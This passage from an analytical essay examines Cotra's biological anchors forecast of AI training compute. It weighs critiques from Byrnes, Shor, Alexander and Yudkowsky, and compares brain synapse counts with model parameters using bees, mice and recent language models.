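- Making a human artefact tends to cost about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as growing its natural counterpart, and Cotra thought that training a model was more like making something than like running it.

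Cotra chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily" and gave no separate figure for the priors, so a forecaster can't treat the whole thousandfold increase as her estimate of the effect of instincts. If her four reasons contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 5.6.

The increase put the median at 10^27 FLOP. She then ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27, reasoning that some company would probably have built a transformative model already if it took so little compute. This moved the median to 10^28 and removed about 30% of the anchor's original probability. That loss of probability was one of her reasons for giving the anchor so little weight.

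In his 2021 post, Byrnes disputed both the increase and the low weight. He argued from assumptions he did not fully accept, mainly that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that people could understand but haven't yet found. If researchers found it and ran it on a computer, it should need about as much data as a brain does. The low cost would not be suspicious, since no company could have used an algorithm that nobody knew.

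Byrnes also thought that the comparison with manufacturing counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s already estimates what a computer would need to match a brain. Byrnes calculated that at 5 billion FLOP per joule, a figure he later said might be too high, such a computer would draw 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a 20-watt brain. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human technology is inefficient would bring it to 200 megawatts, even though the 200 kilowatts already reflected that inefficiency.

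Byrnes expected a mature program to need even less computation than the brain estimate. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might only send a wave of activity around a loop. A computer could calculate a sine wave with one line of code instead of simulating all 30 neurons and their connections.

His point about double counting seems right for the manufacturing comparison, but the estimate still needs an allowance for inborn priors, which he left aside. Two systems with the same learning algorithm might learn at different speeds if only one has an inborn interest in faces and voices.

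### The evolution anchor as an upper extreme

The evolution anchor charges the developer for evolution's entire search. Cotra estimated that animals with nervous systems had existed for about 10^16 seconds. She took a typical ancestor to be as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 × 10^4 × 10^21 = 10^41 FLOP

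The evolution anchor leaves out some of the computation required. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects published criticisms of it. Evolution also needed an environment, and estimates of the computation needed to simulate one range from less than 10^30 FLOP, which would hardly change the total, to 10^60 FLOP to simulate every molecule on Earth. Intelligent life may also have been very lucky to evolve here. People could only find themselves on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth is poor evidence of how much search is normally needed. Accounting for this could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

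Ahuja and Schmidt made an alternative estimate by taking the energy that Earth has received from the Sun and converting it into computation at the efficiency of a human body. This gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

Cotra expected engineers to do better than evolution. Animal populations depend on food and space, not on how many animals an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals survive. She pointed out that AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than those animals' nervous systems together performed in one second. Evolution's total computation is therefore more useful as an upper extreme than as a best guess.

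The table converts each treatment into human lifetimes of brain activity, at 10^24 FLOP per lifetime.

| Treatment | Training cost (FLOP) | Equivalent human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | 1 |
| Byrnes's first guess of 10 to 100 runs, with a brain-like algorithm | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10 to 100 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, final median | 10^28 | 10,000 |
| Reference model, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.2 × 10^30 | 1.2 million |
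| Cotra's genome anchor, median | 3 × 10^33 | 3 billion |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10^17 |

Byrnes and Cotra's genome anchor both account for inherited structure, but their estimates differ by a factor of at least 30 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from how the inherited structure is found. If engineers can work out a learning algorithm by thinking and running small experiments, they need few lifetimes, whereas an automated search that has to compare how well whole lifetimes turn out needs billions.

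### Changing the reference estimate

The reference model has 10^14 parameters and takes 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP to train. Nobody has measured the right corrections for inheritance, so the values here only show how much each kind of correction could matter.

**Leaving out the mostly inborn regions.** A developer might decide that a model for scientific work doesn't need the circuits that control breathing, temperature and reflexes. Leaving them out would remove 4% of the parameters and lower the training compute by about 8%, to 1.1 × 10^30 FLOP. If those regions held 10% of the synapses, in line with their largest plausible share of the brain's volume, training would still take about 10^30 FLOP. The reduction is small, and the model would still need a replacement for the reward signals from those regions.

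The estimate can also include the compute used on failed designs. Ten full training runs would take 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP, and 100 would take 1.2 × 10^32. A model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the compute to train, so 100 trials at that size would take as much compute as one full run. Adding the final full-size run would bring the total to 2.4 × 10^30 FLOP.

The number of attempts could therefore add almost nothing to the estimate or raise it by two orders of magnitude, depending on whether the design faults of large models also appear in small ones. Engineers can test a correction rule on a small model in days. Testing whether a reward signal leads to good judgement after years of experience may be much harder, since a fault in the signal might not show up in a short trial.

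Suppose researchers gave the model useful inherited biases or a better learning rule, so it needed less data but still had 10^14 parameters. Training would take 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with ten times less data, and 1.2 × 10^27 with 1,000 times less. In the second case, the model would learn from 2 × 10^12 tokens, still about 400 times what a person could read in 32 years.

| Change to the reference estimate | Training cost (FLOP) |
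|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| 4% fewer parameters | 1.1 × 10^30 |
| 100 trials at a tenth of the size, then one full run | 2.4 × 10^30 |
| 10 full runs | 1.2 × 10^31 |
| 100 full runs | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| 10 times less data | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| 1,000 times less data | 1.2 × 10^27 |

The last two corrections can cancel out. If finding a design that needed 100 times less data took 100 full runs, each using the smaller amount, the total would again be 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP. Later models would take less compute, because a developer who already had the design would need only one run, at 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Similarly, evolution's search only had to happen once, since each baby inherits the results.

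The data savings are measured relative to a model without special biases. A forecaster who believes existing networks lack something essential should not assume those savings until someone has found a way to achieve them. Without them, the missing inheritance could make the reference estimate too low, because 20 tokens per parameter might not be enough to produce the ability in question.

### What engineers may already supply

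Byrnes argues that people can do most of evolution's design work far more efficiently than evolution did. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, studied how flight works, and built and tested things rather than breeding generations of flying machines. Researchers have developed learning algorithms in much the same way. AlphaStar's learning algorithm had many separate components, yet people wrote all of it except perhaps the values of some settings.

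He also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search works best when its target is complicated and quick to test. A program that recognizes trucks is both, because it has to handle many differences in shape and colour but runs in a fraction of a second. Testing a learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks on a supercomputer, and Byrnes thinks the principles behind it are simple enough for people to discover.

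Cotra was less confident. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks by many small corrections, had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically better at learning from few examples. She doubted that researchers would design a method by hand that matched human learning. She expected them to use the standard method to train a model that then learned new skills by some process of its own. The developer would then have to supply the compute for the search, and the search might need long horizons.

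Language models fit neither view perfectly. Engineers designed the network and its training method, but nobody programmed GPT-3's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input. Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 does something like learning while it reads, though he did not think this would be enough for AGI on its own. Automated training had therefore produced at least a limited learning ability without a search as large as evolution's.

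Reward signals may be harder to design than the learning algorithm. Byrnes expects engineers to ignore most of the brain's inborn reward signals, since an AI system doesn't need to fear spiders. He expects them to start with rewards that are easy to write, then improve them by trial and error. If evolution built as many specialized loss functions as Marblestone suggests in Asterisk, engineers may have to rediscover quite a few of them.

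### Whether human text can stand in for instincts

A model trained on text can learn from the results of human instincts without having those instincts. Instincts lead people to compete and cooperate, and curiosity leads some to spend years on a problem. People write down what they notice, want and discover. From this writing, a model can learn that people fear snakes or that an insult can end a friendship.

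Accumulated culture also gives AI developers a library of ideas to start from, which early humans lacked. As Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, early humans gained nothing from sharing ideas unless others were listening, or from listening unless others had ideas to share. Evolution had to get past this problem before a large brain could learn much from other people.

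Human supervisors who reward a model for promising actions can also replace some inborn reward signals. They already have inherited drives and a lifetime of experience, so the developer doesn't have to write either into the program. Cotra adds that the developer may need relatively few of their judgements. If recognizing good work takes fewer parameters than doing it, the developer could train a small model to predict the judgements and then use that model to train a large one.

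But text isn't a full substitute for what evolution supplied. If it were, it is hard to see why GPT-3 needed 100 lifetimes of language when a child, who has instincts as well as culture, needs far less. People also write little about what everyone learns without words, such as how hard to grip an egg. A model for legal or scientific work may not need this knowledge, but a household robot would.

Learning about a drive is also different from having one. A text-trained model might describe curiosity accurately and still not explore when exploring would help. Developers can reward it for exploring, but then they are designing the drive themselves. Human raters can reward only behaviour they recognize as valuable, and its value is hard to recognize when a plan takes years to succeed or the model knows more about the subject than they do.

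The reference estimate already includes much of the benefit of learning from human text, because its rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models trained on such text. Reducing the 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP again because the model learns from people would count the same benefit twice. If predicting text could not teach the most important abilities, and every sample needed a year of experience instead of about 1.5 seconds, the estimate would rise by a factor of about 20 million, to roughly 2.5 × 10^37 FLOP.

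## Testing the estimate against animals and existing AI models

If a parameter does about as much as a synapse in a human brain, it should do about as much as a synapse in a mouse or a bee. A network with as many parameters as a bee has synapses should be roughly as capable as a bee. Forecasters can check this without building a human-sized model, because networks as large as the brains of small animals already exist.

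Cotra used comparisons of this kind to look for very large errors. If a transformative model took ten orders of magnitude more computation to train than she estimated, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should have matched primates or large birds. Neither seemed to be the case. An error of one or two orders of magnitude is much harder to spot, because nobody has a scale for measuring the capabilities of an animal such as a bee.

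### Brains and models of similar size

The table compares some brains with AI models whose developers have published their size.

| Brain or model | Synapses or parameters | How far below the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10^9 | 100,000 times |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.75 × 10^11 | 570 times |
| PaLM (2022) | 5.4 × 10^11 | 190 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 6.7 × 10^11 | 150 times |
| Mouse | 10^12 | 100 times |
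| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1.05 × 10^12 | 95 times |

The animal figures are rough. Cotra took the mouse figure from Wikipedia. The bee figure appears in *gpt 175bee*, a humorous forum post that proposes measuring AI models in bees, at a billion parameters per bee. The post multiplies 140,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies, the bee's learning centres, by 7,000 synapses per neuron, which is a figure for the human brain.

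The same post estimates that a chinchilla has about 540 billion synapses, half of Cotra's estimate for a mouse, although a chinchilla is a much larger rodent. The chinchilla figure covers only the forebrain, which explains part of the mismatch, and the post reports finding no direct count for chinchillas. A comparison between a model and an animal could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten because of the synapse counts alone.

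### Bees and image networks

Cotra claimed that computer vision models did about as well as bees on visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor tested this claim in *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*, written during an internship at Open Philanthropy. Shor compared how well bees and models sorted pictures into categories after seeing very few examples of each category, a task researchers had already given to both.

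The bee results came from a 2004 maze experiment. A bee flew past a sample picture and then saw four more pictures, each with a tube beside it. Only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. For three days, the bees learned to find an exact copy of the sample. The researchers then tested them with new pictures, where the correct match was a different picture of the same kind of thing, such as another landscape. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

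The bees did no better on the exact copies, so poor eyesight may have limited them more than poor learning. Shor estimated that bees saw each picture at a resolution of only 20 × 20 pixels.

For comparison, Shor picked a small image network from 2019 that got 72.8% right with five categories and one example of each. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories. The network needed about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture. For the bee, Shor applied Carlsmith's method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses. Signals at the synapses take about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and working out when each neuron fires takes about 10^10. If a third of the brain works on the task for five seconds, the total is:

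(3 × 10^9 + 10^10) × 1/3 × 5 ≈ 2 × 10^10 FLOP

The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much computation as the network and did slightly worse. Shor considered this broadly consistent with the biological anchors, since Carlsmith's estimates are uncertain by about two orders of magnitude. Putting the factor of 1,000 into Cotra's model moved the median date from about 2050 to 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

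The result is better evidence about computing rates than about synapses, because less than a quarter of the bee's computation in this estimate takes place at synapses. A wrong synapse count would therefore hardly change the answer. If a human-level model could be 1,000 times smaller than the reference value, it would need only 10^11 parameters, but GPT-3 had more than that and was far below human level.

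### Why animals and models are hard to compare

The network only sorted pictures, whereas a bee also has to fly, navigate and find food with the same brain. One commenter on Shor's post guessed that allowing for this would divide the factor of 1,000 by about 50, leaving a factor of 20. If the number of parameters fell by that factor of 20, the reference value of 10^14 would become 5 × 10^12.

Comparing brains with computers can produce almost any ratio, depending on the task. Shor points out that people use a few quadrillion times more computation than a desktop computer to add two numbers, but that ratio can't be used to estimate how large a human-level model has to be. Animals do better on tasks that evolution prepared them for, but then a researcher can't tell how much of the ability they inherited. A developer knows exactly what data a network was trained on, but nobody has a similar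 record of what evolution built into a bee.

Researchers may also misjudge what an animal is doing. They have debated whether bees can assess numbers or only react to visual patterns. Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* reports a study that concludes bees do process numbers and stresses that tests have to suit an animal's senses and biology. A synapse count also leaves out what a bee's movements contribute. According to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, bees' flight movements produce clearer signals in the brain, so they can recognize complicated patterns with very few brain cells.

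Cotra had similar trouble with mice. She thought there was solid evidence that mice can learn complex behaviours, though the examples she had seen were shorter and simpler than learning a video game. But evolution shaped mice to survive, not to learn tricks, so she expected a model the size of a mouse brain, trained specifically to learn new skills, to be much better at learning than a mouse and worse at the other things a mouse has to do.

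### Models the size of a mouse brain

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has almost exactly as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, by Cotra's figure. The model uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, but the total is the number to compare with a synapse count.

Read strictly, the synapse anchor implies that a language model with around a trillion parameters should be about as capable as a mouse. Models of that size can write computer programs and explain points of law, but they can't climb, build a nest or raise young, as a mouse can. The two sets of abilities overlap so little that neither the model nor the mouse is clearly more capable.

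The most capable models are harder to compare with the estimate because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their sizes, but training compute gives a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with about 2 × 10^12 parameters. If the model used only 5% of its parameters for each token, and the rule applied to all of them, it could have about 9 × 10^12. With the same compute, a model that used all of its 10^14 parameters for each token would have been trained on less than one token per 100 parameters. So the leading models of 2025 probably had at most a tenth as many parameters as the reference value, though developers don't have to follow the rule.

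These models can already do long tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

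### Learning unfamiliar games

Learning a new game is a better test of general ability than knowing facts, because the model can't have memorized the answer. Cotra's case against the genome anchor relied on the fact that no model in 2020 could learn a new game as quickly as a person.

ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, comes close to her example. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading AI model when the test was released was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features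 for managing the model's working notes.

The evidence Cotra relied on in 2020 is therefore out of date, but the new results still don't support the genome anchor. Her genome calculation implied that training a game-learning model would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4's training had used almost 2,000 times as much by 2025, and in March 2026 the best models still failed nearly every game.

The results fit the synapse anchor somewhat better. Cotra assumed that the game-learning model would need a tenth of a mouse's computing rate, but only 3 billion parameters. A tenth of a mouse's synapses would be 10^11. With that many parameters, her formula gives:

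10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (10^11)^0.8 ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to the compute used for Grok 4, and models that can learn such games appeared about a year later. The match may be a coincidence, because Cotra's calculation describes a model trained only to learn games, in one-hour samples, while much of the tested models' training was on text. Perhaps somebody could have trained a small specialized model much earlier with much less compute. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from its score how many parameters the ability requires.

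### Why models far smaller than a brain can do so much

One explanation is that the reference value is too high. A commenter on *gpt 175bee* concluded from the abilities of current models that a parameter is worth ten to a hundred synapses, at least in models trained for a very long time. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that language models had at most about a trillion connections and the brain had 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's.

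Hinton's comparison is about factual knowledge, which probably takes up very little of a brain. A person takes in roughly 500 million tokens of language by the age of 32. Remembering all of them at 16 bits each would take 8 × 10^9 bits, which is less than 0.002% of what 10^14 synapses could store at 4.7 bits each. Mistral Large 4 could hold nearly 500 times as much at 3.6 bits per parameter. So a model a hundred times smaller than a brain can easily know more facts than a person, even if a parameter stores no more than a synapse.

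Another commenter on the same post thinks size matters less than the total computation spent on training, because a small network trained for a long time can match a large one trained briefly. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or three human lifetimes of brain activity by Carlsmith's best guess, although the model has 150 times fewer parameters than the reference value. A reply points out that no amount of ordinary training can make up for a network too small to contain a good solution.

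The models might instead lack abilities that require the missing parameters. As a third commenter put it, GPT-3 may already do its own task as well as a person or better, but human brains also do other things. Controlling a body and learning from little experience could be such abilities. Missing parameters are a less convincing explanation for the early failures on ARC-AGI-3. Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, and training budgets can't have grown nearly enough in that time to pay for models a hundred times larger. Under the token rule, such models would take 10,000 times as much compute to train. The improvement more likely came from better training or better use of the same parameters.

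Training on human text could also be a shortcut that lets models match brains at a smaller size. It doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Shor's image network learned without text and still beat bees with far less computation. But that comparison covered only one narrow task, so text may still account for much of what larger models can do.

The reference value looks too high, probably by a factor of ten or more, for work that people can describe in writing. The evidence is much weaker for abilities that people rarely write down, because no model has yet matched an animal in everything the animal does.

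### Whether the anchor made Cotra's forecast late

If the anchor is too high, that might explain why Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, instead attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. His argument uses effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently current methods use it.

Cotra expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected the same. According to Epoch AI's data, the amount of computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year and methods became three times as efficient, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its estimated date for human-level AI moved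 from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had based her rate on a study of image recognition. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to match a network called AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't practise on a task that nobody has achieved. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Alexander says later research found that progress is instead faster at the frontier and slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

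The forecast date depends more on growth in compute than on the anchor. Suppose the true parameter count is 100 times lower than the forecaster thinks, so training takes 10,000 times less compute under the token rule. Correcting this error brings the date forward by about seven years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, but by only about four if it grows by a factor of 10.7. A hundredfold mistake in the anchor could therefore explain some of the delay but not all of it. For the same reason, a forecast that got the date right would be poor evidence that its anchor was right.

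Alexander also thinks that each of Cotra's three horizons was wrong by at least a factor of ten, but that the high and low estimates cancelled out. He can't tell whether the method worked as intended or the result was luck. A LessWrong writer replied that cancelling errors don't justify the method. Rough estimates work well when each guess is nearly right, since five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give a combined error of about five. Averaging doesn't help if the process behind the guesses is disconnected from reality, and the writer saw the enormous number of nematodes in the evolution anchor as a sign that it was.

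The reply also disputed Alexander's claim that AI had advanced without a major change of method. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute much more while answering, as well as by enlarging the training run. Alexander considers this too small a change to explain the forecast's error. Another reader agreed, because long answers eventually cost more than paying a person to do the work. The change still matters for the synapse anchor because a model can now become more capable without gaining parameters.

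David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) less efficient than the brain, give or take one order of magnitude, based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI methods of 2020, so a forecaster could have reached nearly the same figure in 2000 or 2040.

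That is a problem because the model starts from the methods of 2020 and applies algorithmic progress for every later year. If somebody had made the same adjustment in 2000 and added progress of 30% a year, the compute requirement for 2020 would have been about 190 times lower than Cotra's, or about 3.5 billion times lower at the later estimate of 200% a year. The comparison with the brain isn't specific to 2020, although other parts of her estimate are, including the amount of data that networks need and the number of operations they perform per parameter. It is therefore unclear how much progress her starting point already included. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

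The forecast was also too confident. Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* gives the forecast's probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Alexander now says the most common expectations range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had earlier criticized the model for treating algorithmic progress as a single fixed number instead of a range that could change over time.

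### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote it as a dialogue and invented Open Philanthropy's lines.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems reasonable because we know less about how brains compute. His example is Hans Moravec, who expected human-level AI around 2010, once supercomputers could perform 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

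On Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know, and how much computing power an AI needs at that level of knowledge. Only the growth in computing power is easy to extrapolate. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, so he expected estimates of the computing power needed to be too high if they were based on the methods of the day. He also expected a good design to need less computation than a brain. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so the brain must do much of its work in parallel, while a chip can do a billion steps in sequence in the same time. A thousand slow processors can't always imitate one fast chip, even though the chip can imitate all of them by taking turns.

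Yudkowsky doubted that researchers could measure better methods simply by how much compute they save. At Cotra's rate of progress, the methods of 2006 should have matched any AI system of 2021 with only about 50 times as much computing power. He thought this was plainly false, because networks with many layers hardly worked at all in 2006.

Defenders of the report replied that it never assumed developers would use the methods of 2020. If one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable by a certain year, somebody may well have found a cheaper route by then, so the estimated year is a loose upper limit. Yudkowsky answered that this argument holds only if the expensive route would work. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

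The evidence since then is mixed. Alexander points out that no entirely new approach has replaced neural networks and that performance has mostly kept improving predictably with effective compute, which counts against Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling. But Yudkowsky also predicted that nobody would reach human-level AI by training models with 300 trillion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has almost 300 times fewer parameters than that. He gave mixture-of-experts designs, which Mistral Large 4 uses, as an example of a more efficient method that might come along, though he didn't expect that one to succeed.

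The comparison with 20 watts is too strong in one respect. Unlike power consumption alone, parameters and training compute predict how well artificial networks perform, so forecasters have good reason to use them when comparing one network with another. The objection still applies to estimating parameters from synapses, because we can't tell from a pattern among artificial networks where a brain would fall on the same scale.
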